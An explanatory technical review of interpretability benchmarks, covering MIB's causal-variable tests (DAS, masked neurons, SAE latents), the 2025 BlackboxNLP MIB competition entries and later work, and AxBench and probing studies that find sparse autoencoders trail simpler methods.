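The software repeats the experiment for many pairs of a base input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the causal model and the network give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[\,\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\,\big]$$

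Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model, $X$ is the variable, $\mathcal{N}$ is the network and $\Pi$ is the set of features that supposedly hold $X$. The arrow means "takes the value it has on $c$", and the square bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. Mueller and colleagues use only pairs where the model answers both inputs correctly without intervention, so the scores cover only how a model succeeds, not why it makes mistakes.

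An intervention that does nothing can still get a fair score, depending on the task. For the carry task, half of the pairs are random, and the other half keep the tens digits the same but change the carry, like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Doing nothing gives the expected answer for about half of the random pairs and none of the others, so it would score about 25%. For the RAVEL cities in MIB, half of the prompts ask about an attribute other than the one under test, which the intervention should leave unchanged, so doing nothing would score about 50%.

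### The five baselines

A method must choose coordinates for describing an activation and identify which of them hold the concept.

| Baseline | Coordinates | Which ones the intervention replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | The model's own neurons | All of them |
| DBM | The model's own neurons | Those a learned mask selects |
| DBM with PCA | Principal components | Those a learned mask selects |
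| DBM with SAE | SAE latents | Those a learned mask selects |
| DAS | Directions learned for this concept | All the learned directions |

DBM (desiderata-based masking) gives every coordinate a switch between 0 and 1, much like the mask in SAEBench's RAVEL test. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the featurizer, $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the activations on the two inputs, and $m$ is the list of switches, the new coordinates are

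$$z = (1 - m) \odot \mathcal{F}(h_b) + m \odot \mathcal{F}(h_c)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The software converts $z$ back into an ordinary activation, lets the network finish, and adjusts the switches to bring its output closer to the causal model's. Mueller and colleagues added no penalty for turning on many switches, so a mask may select hundreds of coordinates if that works best.

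DAS learns the coordinates themselves. It starts with a fixed number of random directions at right angles to each other and rotates them by gradient descent until swapping the activation's values along them produces the output that the causal model predicts. Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions for the carry. For the letter of a multiple-choice answer, they used half as many directions as the activation has coordinates, because the model needs more dimensions to represent a token. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in transformed coordinates.

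*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if their values add up to more than 1.8. The causal model has one variable for each input. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and we replace the first variable's value with its value from (1, 1). Both variables are now 1, so the answer should be "true".

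| | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Counterfactual input (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Swap the first neuron | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate, rotate again | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Swapping the neuron fails because each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. The network represents the two inputs separately along directions rotated 20 degrees from its neurons. In a real model, nobody knows the angle and there are thousands of dimensions, so DAS has to learn the directions from examples.

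### DAS did best

For multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. The counterfactuals can separate these steps. Suppose the right option is the fourth, lettered D, in the base question, but the second in the counterfactual, where the options are lettered Q, R, S and T. Swapping in only the counterfactual's position should make the language model answer B, the second letter in the base question. Swapping in the counterfactual's answer letter should make it answer R.

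Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions at every layer, kept the best one for each layer, and reported both the average over layers and the best single layer. These are the IIA percentages for Gemma-2 on the easy ARC science questions:

| Method | Answer letter: average | Best layer | Position: average | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 | 76 | 88 |
| Masked neurons | 82 | 99 | 63 | 80 |
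| Masked principal components | 78 | 98 | 64 | 81 |
| Masked SAE latents | 70 | 89 | 54 | 70 |
| Full vector | 63 | 100 | 43 | 74 |

The full vector's 100% is little evidence that the concept has been located. Late in the network, the activation at the last token has to contain the letter the model is about to output, so copying the whole activation copies the letter along with everything else. The average over layers is more useful for comparing methods, because it also covers layers where an activation holds both the position and the letter and a method has to separate them. The average also includes layers where the concept may be absent, so it doesn't directly measure the best a method can do.

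The layers where the method works also provide some evidence for the causal model. In Gemma-2, information about the position starts at the correct option's letter and moves to the last token in the middle layers. The method can locate the answer letter only in later layers. One would expect this order if the model finds the position first and then looks up the letter.

On the tasks that use IIA, DAS has a higher average than masked neurons in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest gap is for the answer letter in Qwen-2.5 on the simple multiple-choice questions, where DAS scores 86% and masked neurons 46%. The exception is the carry in Gemma-2, where no method works.

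The RAVEL scores are less encouraging. Across layers, DAS averages 75% for a city's continent in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, but only 57% and 58% for its country. Leaving the model unchanged would score about 50%. At its best layers, DAS reaches 67% and 64% for country, but even there it separates country from the other attributes only partly.

The Mary and John sentences (IOI) need a different score, because their causal model predicts a number. Wang and colleagues had found that four attention heads in GPT-2 small carry two signals about the repeated name, namely which name it is and whether it came first or second. Mueller and colleagues fitted a formula for the margin, in logits, by which the model prefers the right name:

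$$\text{margin} = 0.069 + 2.018\,P + 0.687\,T$$

$P$ is the position signal and $T$ is the name signal. Each is 1 normally and −1 if the intervention inverts it. The formula predicts a margin of 2.77 for an untouched sentence and −1.26 when only the position is inverted, in which case the model should prefer the wrong name. The score is the mean squared difference between the predicted margin and the model's real margin, so lower is better. For position, DAS scores 2.20, masked neurons 2.22 and whole heads 2.45. For the name, the scores are 2.08, 2.35 and 2.82. A mean squared error of 2.2 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 logits, so even with DAS, the model's margin matches the causal model's prediction only loosely here.

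DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions by training on the same kind of test that determines its score. Mueller and colleagues say its lead is unsurprising and treat it as an upper reference point for methods that don't know the concept in advance. Atticus Geiger, one of the inventors of DAS, also co-led MIB, and the suite rests on the theory for which he and his colleagues designed DAS, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

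### What a low score means, and what a high one means

All five methods do poorly on the carry. On Gemma-2, their averages are between 29% and 33%, barely above the 25% for doing nothing, and Mueller and colleagues describe them as at chance. Llama-3.1 shows faint signs of a carry, with 54% for DAS, 47% for masked neurons and 35% for the full vector. At its best layer, DAS reaches 65%. Mueller and colleagues think the models differ because only Llama-3.1 encodes a number like 47 as one token.

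A low score could mean that the method failed to find the carry or that the model never computes one. The model might, for instance, estimate the size of the sum and work out its last digit separately. The score doesn't separate these cases because it tests the causal model and the chosen features together. The search was also narrow, covering only two tokens, the last one in the prompt and the last one of the second number.

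Mueller and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the models store the carry in a non-linear form that none of the baselines can isolate. This would be unusual. Researchers have found non-linear representations in small networks trained on artificial tasks, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable this way.

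Comparing methods helps show whether a low score is due to the method or the causal model. On the ARC questions, DAS scores 88% for the answer letter, so the causal model must be roughly right about that variable, and other methods' lower scores are due to the methods themselves. No method succeeds on the carry variable in Gemma-2, so the small differences between their scores don't show which one is better.

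A high score isn't conclusive either. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found features for "the first word implies the second" with an IIA of 100%. But further analysis split those features into two parts, each identifying one of the words. The model had stored the two words side by side, and the features did not encode the relation between them. IIA doesn't distinguish a stored relation from a stored pair of words if swapping either one has the same effect on the answer.

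The score also depends on limiting what the featurizer can do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted featurizer can match any network to any algorithm. DAS avoids this because it can only rotate the activation.

### Are SAE latents really no better than neurons?

Mueller and colleagues say in the published paper's abstract that SAE features are "not better than neurons", but the detailed results are somewhat worse for SAEs than that. Sixteen combinations of model and concept have scores for both masked SAE latents and masked neurons, and the neurons have the higher average in every one. The gap ranges from 1 to 14 percentage points and averages about 7. The average gap is largest on the ARC questions, at about 12 points, and smallest on RAVEL, at about 3. At the best layer, SAE latents score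 higher in three combinations, by one point each.

Mueller and colleagues also describe SAE latents as the worst choice apart from the full vector, except on the simple multiple-choice questions, where principal components did very poorly. They suspect that about 100 examples were too few to compute good components. RAVEL is another exception in their scores, since principal components are slightly behind SAE latents in all six comparisons.

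A good reason not to read much into the gap between SAEs and DAS is that DAS learns from labeled examples of the concept, while the SAE was trained on general text. That difference doesn't explain why neurons did better than SAE latents, because neurons aren't designed for the task either, and both get a mask learned from the same labeled examples.

Reconstruction error is a more serious problem. Mueller and colleagues add the error back after the swap, but they take it from the base input:

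$$h' = \hat{h}_{\text{swapped}} + (h_b - \hat{h}_b)$$

where $\hat{h}_b$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $h_b$. If the SAE fails to capture some of the information about the answer, that information stays at its old value whatever the mask selects. Neurons don't have this problem, because turning on every switch copies the whole activation.

The best-layer scores fit this explanation. For the answer letter in Gemma-2 on the ARC questions, copying the full activation vector scores 100%, and masked neurons and masked principal components score within two points of that. SAE latents reach only 89%, even though their mask could also select every latent. Some of the information about the letter may therefore be in the SAE's reconstruction error. A badly trained mask could also lower the score, and a test that uses the counterfactual's reconstruction error instead of the base input's would help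 distinguish the two explanations.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that adding the error back often lowered RAVEL scores by about two points, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The two suites compute their RAVEL scores differently, but MIB's gap between neurons and SAE latents on this task is only one to four points, so the error could account for much of it. The effect would have to be much larger on the ARC questions to explain the gap there.

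The masks may also be harder to train on SAE latents, because there are many more switches to set and a latent that is inactive on both inputs provides no information about its switch. Mueller and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 on every task except IOI, and say they didn't search exhaustively for the best settings for any method. A shortage of examples is probably not the main cause, because the gap is at least as large on the ARC questions, with about 9,000 training pairs, as on the simple multiple-choice questions, with about 300.

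The choice of SAEs also matters. Mueller and colleagues used two public collections from 2024, Gemma Scope for Gemma-2 and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1. Neither uses Matryoshka training, which later did best on SAEBench's RAVEL test and might narrow the gap. The result is still a reason for caution about using a public SAE to isolate a concept one can already define.

### Why SAEBench can favor SAE latents

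SAEBench seems to show the opposite. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma Scope SAE latents scored well above MLP neurons, principal components and single coordinates of the residual stream on automated interpretability. Both suites include Gemma Scope, so differences in SAE quality can't fully explain the contrasting results.

SAEBench's automated interpretability test measures how well a short description predicts when a single unit fires, while MIB measures whether replacing the values of a whole set of units has the right effect. Suppose a model's knowledge of which country Paris is in lies along a direction that involves 400 neurons, each of which also helps to represent many other things. These neurons would do badly on SAEBench's test because no one could describe what any of them does. A mask could still select all 400, and replacing their values could make the model answer "Japan".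 MIB does not lower the score for using a large set.

A latent can have the opposite problem. One that fires on mentions of France is easy to describe and would score well on automated interpretability. But if the model also uses other latents to answer questions about Paris, or uses information that the SAE fails to reconstruct, swapping that latent would change the answer only some of the time.

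SAEBench's sparse probing test also favors concepts that fit into a single unit, and SAE latents beat single coordinates of the residual stream there too, which is consistent with MIB. An SAE can gather information that the model spreads over many coordinates into a few readable latents. This helps anyone who wants to inspect the model, but it doesn't raise the SAE's MIB score.

The suites agree where they run similar tests. SAEBench takes its upper reference score on RAVEL from a supervised method that combines a version of DAS with a mask, and this method did much better than typical SAEs. Mueller and colleagues limit their conclusion to concepts that researchers already know. DAS needs a causal model and pairs of inputs, so it can't help someone who doesn't yet know which concepts a model uses.

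## What have researchers submitted to MIB since its release?

The largest organized test of new methods on MIB took place in 2025 at BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language-processing networks. Four teams entered ten methods in a competition, eight for finding circuits and two for locating concepts. The organizers, Arad and colleagues, report that the entries matched or beat even the strongest baselines, but the detailed scores are more mixed. The circuit entries mostly raised CPR, which rewards circuits for favoring the right answer, and barely changed CMD, the distance between a circuit's behavior and the full model's. The concept track had the largest gains, but it isn't certain that those entries found concepts the models use.

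The count of four teams also overstates how many groups took part. Eight of the nine people behind the concept entries also worked on one of the circuit entries, and two of the organizers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, were on another circuit team.

### Averaging the scores of several methods

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble, P-Ens, averages the scores that EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations give each edge. This plain average worked better than taking the highest of the three scores, which favors edges that any method rates highly, or the lowest, which favors edges that all three rate highly.

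Their sequential ensemble, S-Ens, uses EAP-IG-inputs scores to initialize edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask over the edges. The software ranks the edges in each layer by the absolute value of their EAP-IG scores, converts the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each edge, and trains the mask for 1,000 steps. The mask has no negative values, so it can't distinguish edges that help the right answer from edges that hurt it. Mondorf and colleagues therefore assign each edge a sign afterwards, taken from either the original EAP-IG score or a gradient. Hybrid-Ens averages the mask's signed scores with the three sets of scores in P-Ens.

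### Choosing edges more carefully

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores and used three techniques to change how the software picks edges based on them. Most circuit research tries to improve the scores instead.

Bootstrapping removes edges with unstable scores. When Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the scores on ten samples of the training data, 9.1% of GPT-2 small's edges on the Mary and John sentences (IOI) were positive in some samples and negative in others. They therefore draw ten random resamples, compute each edge's average score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and keep the edge only if the whole interval

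$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}}$$

is on one side of a threshold. An edge with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an interval from about 0.02 to 0.08, so it would pass a threshold of zero. The interval is narrower than its nominal 95% confidence suggests. The spread across resamples already estimates the uncertainty in an edge's score, and dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ gives only the uncertainty in the average of the ten resamples. Without that division, the interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.15, and the edge would fail.

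The positive-negative ratio reserves part of the circuit for helpful edges. If the circuit has room for 1,000 edges and the ratio is 0.6, the software first takes the 600 edges with the highest positive scores, then fills the other 400 places with the remaining edges whose scores are largest in absolute value.

Integer linear programming replaces MIB's greedy search, which works backward from the output and adds the best available edge at each step. Suppose a circuit can have only two edges. One edge into the output scores 5, but the only edge leading to it scores 1. Another edge into the output scores 4, and the edge leading to it also scores 4. The greedy search picks the edge that scores 5 and ends with a total of 6, while integer linear programming finds the connected pair that totals 8.

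On the public test sets, the combination that Nikankin and colleagues chose for CMD improved it on four of six model-task pairs, by less than 0.003 each, and made it worse on the other two. Their combination for CPR also helped on four of six, but the only sizable gain was from 2.27 to 2.51, on IOI with Qwen. They note that integer programming was much better than the greedy search at maximizing the total score, but that the resulting circuits were not much more faithful. This suggests that the edge scores are now the main limitation.

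### Following whole paths

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects), score entire routes from the input to the output. Ordinary patching of the edge from component A to component B changes B's output, and every later component that reads B then reacts. IPE passes the change along one chosen route only. For a route from A through B to the output, it computes

$$\Delta_A = f_A(x'_A) - f_A(x_A), \qquad \Delta_B = f_B(x_B + \Delta_A) - f_B(x_B)$$

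where $f$ is what a component computes, $x$ is its normal input and $x'$ is its counterfactual input. It then adds $\Delta_B$ to the final residual stream and measures how the logits change. Another version removes A's contribution instead of replacing it with a counterfactual one.

A model has too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the output and extends a partial path backward only while its effect stays above a threshold. On GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, but only 47.6% of its edges. MIB requires a score for each edge, so Brunello and colleagues add up the scores of all the paths that contain it.

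### How the circuit entries scored

All three circuit teams have results for the three combinations below, which were mandatory in the competition. Each cell shows CMD and then CPR on the private test set.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 |
| P-Ens | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
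| S-Ens | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid-Ens | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| IPE, counterfactual | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 |

Hybrid-Ens has an average CPR of 1.83, against 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs. The baseline figures come from Mondorf and colleagues. Arad and colleagues list slightly different ones (1.85, 1.63 and 1.16), but Hybrid-Ens leads either way. Most of its advantage comes from GPT-2 small, and its 0.04 lead on multiple choice means little with only 50 test questions. Its average CMD is the same as the baseline's, possibly in part because Mondorf and colleagues tuned edge pruning to minimize CMD minus CPR. CPR varies by tenths and CMD mostly by hundredths, so minimizing the difference mostly means raising CPR.

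IPE is among the best methods on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen it does not do much better than choosing edges at random. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few edges in Qwen, which is the deeper model.

The edge-selection team covered more of the benchmark. On IOI with Llama, it raised CPR from the baseline's 2.08 to 2.39. But on multiple choice with Llama, its CMD was 0.45, which is worse than EAP-IG-inputs (0.14) but better than random edges (0.74). Neither paper explains this result. Bootstrapping is one possible cause, since bootstrapping alone raised CMD from 0.14 to 0.33 on Qwen's multiple-choice validation questions.

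Older baselines also kept the highest CPR in four of the nine combinations that had entries. The node-level method NAP-IG leads on multiple choice with Gemma, by 1.71 to 1.70, and with Llama, by 1.87 to 1.22.

Many cells in the results are empty. The ensembles and IPE have scores for only three of MIB's 11 combinations, and nobody submitted results for Llama on the ARC questions. No entry has a score on the model with a known circuit, so the competition doesn't show whether higher CPR came with more accurate circuits. It also didn't measure how much compute each method used. Hybrid-Ens runs four methods and needs a search for good training settings, while integer programming becomes much slower as the number of edges grows. Arad and colleagues say that directly comparing the methods' compute requirements would be valuable. They caution that an empty cell doesn't prove a method needs a lot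 of compute, because a team may have run out of memory or time before the deadline.

### Two extensions of DAS

Both concept entries came from Lea Hirlimann and colleagues. They extend distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns to rotate an activation so that a concept lies along a few directions. The non-linear version adds a small two-layer network during training:

$$h = \mathrm{GELU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d h)$$

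GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. These nonlinear functions let training mix features in ways that a rotation can't. The orthogonal version omits the two-layer network and applies only the tanh.

These are the average interchange intervention accuracies over layers, in percent. A dash means that the team submitted no result.

| Model and concept | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
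|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, a city's continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Llama, a city's country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Llama, a city's language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama, the carry in addition | 54 | 53 | – |
| Llama, answer letter | 94 | – | 95 |
| Llama, answer position | 77 | – | 81 |
| Qwen, answer letter | 86 | 90 | 89 |
| Qwen, answer position | 78 | 78 | 81 |

The gains on cities are large, given that doing nothing would score about 50%. The best layer's score for a city's country rose from 64% to 79%. The multiple-choice gains are much smaller, and the score for the carry didn't improve. The team submitted nothing for Gemma, IOI or the ARC questions.

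### Did the featurizer find the concept or add it?

Arad and colleagues say that the concept results need more checks, citing a proof by Sutter and colleagues that an unrestricted featurizer can match any network to any algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible answer has some activation that would produce it. A flexible enough featurizer can then work like a lookup table, supplying for each pair of inputs an activation that makes the network give whatever answer the causal model predicts, even if the network never computes the concept.

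Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They trained non-linear featurizers on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, looking for a variable that records the order of the names in IOI sentences. These featurizers reached near-perfect accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learned it. In the largest model, linear featurizers came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their scores followed the model's ability more closely than those of the non-linear featurizers.

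It is unclear how much of this applies to the DAS extensions. Arad and colleagues write that the non-linear version uses its two-layer network only during training. If the final featurizer is a rotation, it has much less freedom than the ones Sutter and colleagues tested. The scores also give some reason to doubt that flexibility explains the gains. The orthogonal version does about as well as the more flexible one on cities, and it failed to improve the carry, though a featurizer that could fit anything should have done so. Flexibility could still explain some of the gains.

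The most direct check would be to train the same featurizer on a copy of Llama with random weights. Any accuracy above the do-nothing score on that copy would have to come from the featurizer. Researchers could also train it on an arbitrary concept, such as a random label for each city, or plot accuracy against the featurizer's complexity to see how flexible it must be to get the result.

Another check is to test the featurizer on names that weren't in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues did this, their non-linear featurizer's accuracy fell sharply. MIB's private IOI set contains new names, so an IOI entry would have been a version of this test.

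### Results from 2026

Later circuit papers still use MIB's data and scores, but often in ways that don't allow a direct ranking. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which replaces the ordinary gradients in EAP and EAP-IG-inputs with gradients from a simplified version of the model. RelP had the best CMD on three of Llama's five tasks and the second best on the other two. This result is more useful than another gain on GPT-2 small, because Llama is MIB's largest model and the competition left much of it untested.

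*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMD and CPR scores comparable to EAP-IG's, using MIB's prompts for two of its tasks. Its CPRs for EAP-IG-inputs on IOI range from 0.97 to 1.50, while Arad and colleagues report 1.63 to 3.20. The models or the rule for selecting edges may differ, so its CPRs shouldn't be compared directly with the competition's.

The two scores conflict most visibly in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which introduces JunTALearner, a method that accounts for interactions between components. Over 12 combinations of model and task, JunTALearner's CMD averages about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for a rival method, MAttr. But MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot the full model's margin. A leaderboard sorted by CPR would put MAttr first, even though its average CMD is worse than the 0.72 that Mueller and colleagues found for random edges.

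*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses MIB's data to examine whether circuits explain a model's mistakes. It computes CPR and CMD for EAP-IG circuits separately on the questions a model answers correctly and those it gets wrong. Llama gets 122 of the 586 hard ARC test questions wrong. An average over all the questions could hide that a circuit reproduces the correct answers but not the errors.

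Some newer work also measures compute. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activity from earlier components and drops the weak connections, without patching or gradients. The paper reports that on 16 InterpBench cases and IOI, CircuitLasso recovered the known circuits about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG in a fraction of the time. It measures accuracy by counting wrong and missing edges, so the results complement MIB's faithfulness scores but can't be ranked against them.

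In the concept track, *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) handles non-linear structure by dividing a model's activations into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a center and ten directions of variation. The method describes an activation by its region and its position within that region. It beat masked neurons on five of eight tasks and often came close to DAS, though these scores come from MIB's validation data, not its private test set. The method learns its regions from 100 million activations without concept labels, so it has less opportunity than a supervised featurizer to build in the concept it is supposed to find.

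*Slaying the Hydra* and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* also use public test data instead of the private set. The organizers kept the leaderboard open after the competition, and its file history shows that the developers were still fixing the code about six months after they created it.

For 2026, BlackboxNLP replaced the MIB competition with a Reproducibility Challenge, run by most of the same organizers. The organizers asked researchers to recheck published interpretability results using stronger baselines, including random ones, and to test whether the findings hold on other models and tasks. They explicitly welcomed negative results.

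## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, so even the top-ranked SAE may not be worth using. In its sparse probing test, for example, the natural comparison for a single latent is a single raw coordinate of the residual stream. But someone who wanted to detect French text would train an ordinary probe on all the coordinates. An SAE that beats the single coordinate and every other SAE can still do worse than that probe. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, probes trained with labels reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

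Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore argue for testing SAEs on tasks that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reason that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals, such as detecting that a model is deceiving its users, they should already do something that other tools can't. MIB's comparison of SAE latents with neurons was one outside test. Three others appeared in 2025, and simpler methods beat SAEs in all three. Later work narrowed the gap in steering, which means pushing a model's output toward a chosen concept.

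### AxBench: building the data

Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's machine-written labels for Gemma Scope latents. Every concept therefore comes with a latent that supposedly represents it, which should help SAEs if the labels are right.

The labeled text is synthetic. For each concept, AxBench has 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without:

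- For positive examples, GPT-4o-mini answers ordinary instructions while working the concept into its response.
- For negative examples, the Gemma model answers instructions normally.
- The test data also include hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. If the concept were the Golden Gate Bridge, a hard negative might mention the card game bridge.

Each example costs less than $0.00006 to generate, so the training data for one concept cost less than a cent.

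### How the main methods work

Difference-in-means (DiffMean) averages the model's activations over the positive examples, does the same for the negative ones, and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neg}}$$

Suppose activations have two coordinates and average (5, 2) with the concept and (1, 2) without it. The difference is (4, 0), which DiffMean scales to length 1 to get $w = (1, 0)$, so the concept lies along the first coordinate. DiffMean detects the concept by taking the dot product of $w$ and a token's activation. It steers by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model generates text.

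ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, also uses one direction per concept but learns it by training on both jobs at once. It gives each token $j$ a detection score $s_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)$ and then changes every activation in the passage:

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} s_j\Big)\, w$$

The added amount is the average of the $k$ highest detection scores. Training adjusts $w$ to make the model more likely to write the positive responses when this amount is added. A penalty keeps the other tokens' detection scores low.

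The SAE needs no training on the concept. It uses the latent that Neuronpedia labels with the concept, detecting with that latent's encoder direction and steering with its decoder direction. A variant, SAE-A, instead uses whichever latent best separates the training examples.

Wu and colleagues also tried prompting and three kinds of finetuning. To steer by prompting, they had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the user's request. Full finetuning changes all the model's weights, LoRA trains small additions to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations.

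### AxBench: scores and results

Detection scores are AUROCs, here the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. For steering, the model answers instructions while the method pushes it toward the concept. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

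$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with 2 points for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency scores $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$. A zero on any part makes the whole score zero, so a model that only repeats "bridge bridge bridge" scores zero. Each concept has ten instructions. Wu and colleagues try 14 steering strengths, choose the one that scores best on half of the instructions and report its score on the other half.

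These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (Gemma-2-2B only, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

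Prompting steered best, followed by finetuning. Prompting scored about 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B and had a much larger lead there than on Gemma-2-2B, where LoReFT roughly tied it. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting only at the earlier layer of the smaller model. SAEs were far behind all of these methods but not far behind DiffMean. DiffMean steered better than the SAE for 59% of concepts, counting ties as half.

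On detection, SAE-A's score shows that the dictionary usually has a useful latent, but the labels often point to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels lean toward single words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor results. The detection task also seems fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words scores 0.914, presumably because GPT-4o-mini uses telltale words when asked to mention a concept.

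Methods that detect concepts well don't always steer well. The linear probe was nearly the best at detection but among the worst at steering, and choosing SAE latents by how well they detect concepts made steering slightly worse. A direction that indicates when a concept is present in the input may have little effect on what the model writes next.

### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for situations in which SAEs might help with probing. They argued that if latents correspond to concepts, a probe built on a few of them should be more robust, especially when data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabeled or different from the training data.

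They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The ordinary methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token. The SAE probes used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents, picked by the same rule as in SAEBench's sparse probing.

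With so many SAEs to choose from, one of them would look best on almost any test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a "quiver of arrows" comparison. They imagined two researchers, one with only the ordinary methods and one who also has SAE probes. Each picks the method that does best on validation data and reports its score on separate test data. Suppose logistic regression gets 0.90 on validation data and an SAE probe gets 0.91, so the second researcher picks the SAE probe. If it then gets 0.88 on the test data and logistic regression gets 0.90, having SAEs available has made the result worse.

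With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the second researcher picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. The harder conditions did not change the outcome:

- **Scarce data.** With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any size.
- **Unbalanced classes.** The same was true when positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
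- **Wrong labels.** Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation data would be unreliable here too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe was no better on average.
- **Shifted data.** On eight tasks, they changed the test examples, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression again generalized better overall.

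SAE probes did win on some datasets. Smith and colleagues interpret the study as showing that SAE probes still have an advantage when labels are badly corrupted, and possibly when data are very scarce. But a researcher would need to know in advance which datasets favor SAE probes, and validation scores didn't identify them well enough.

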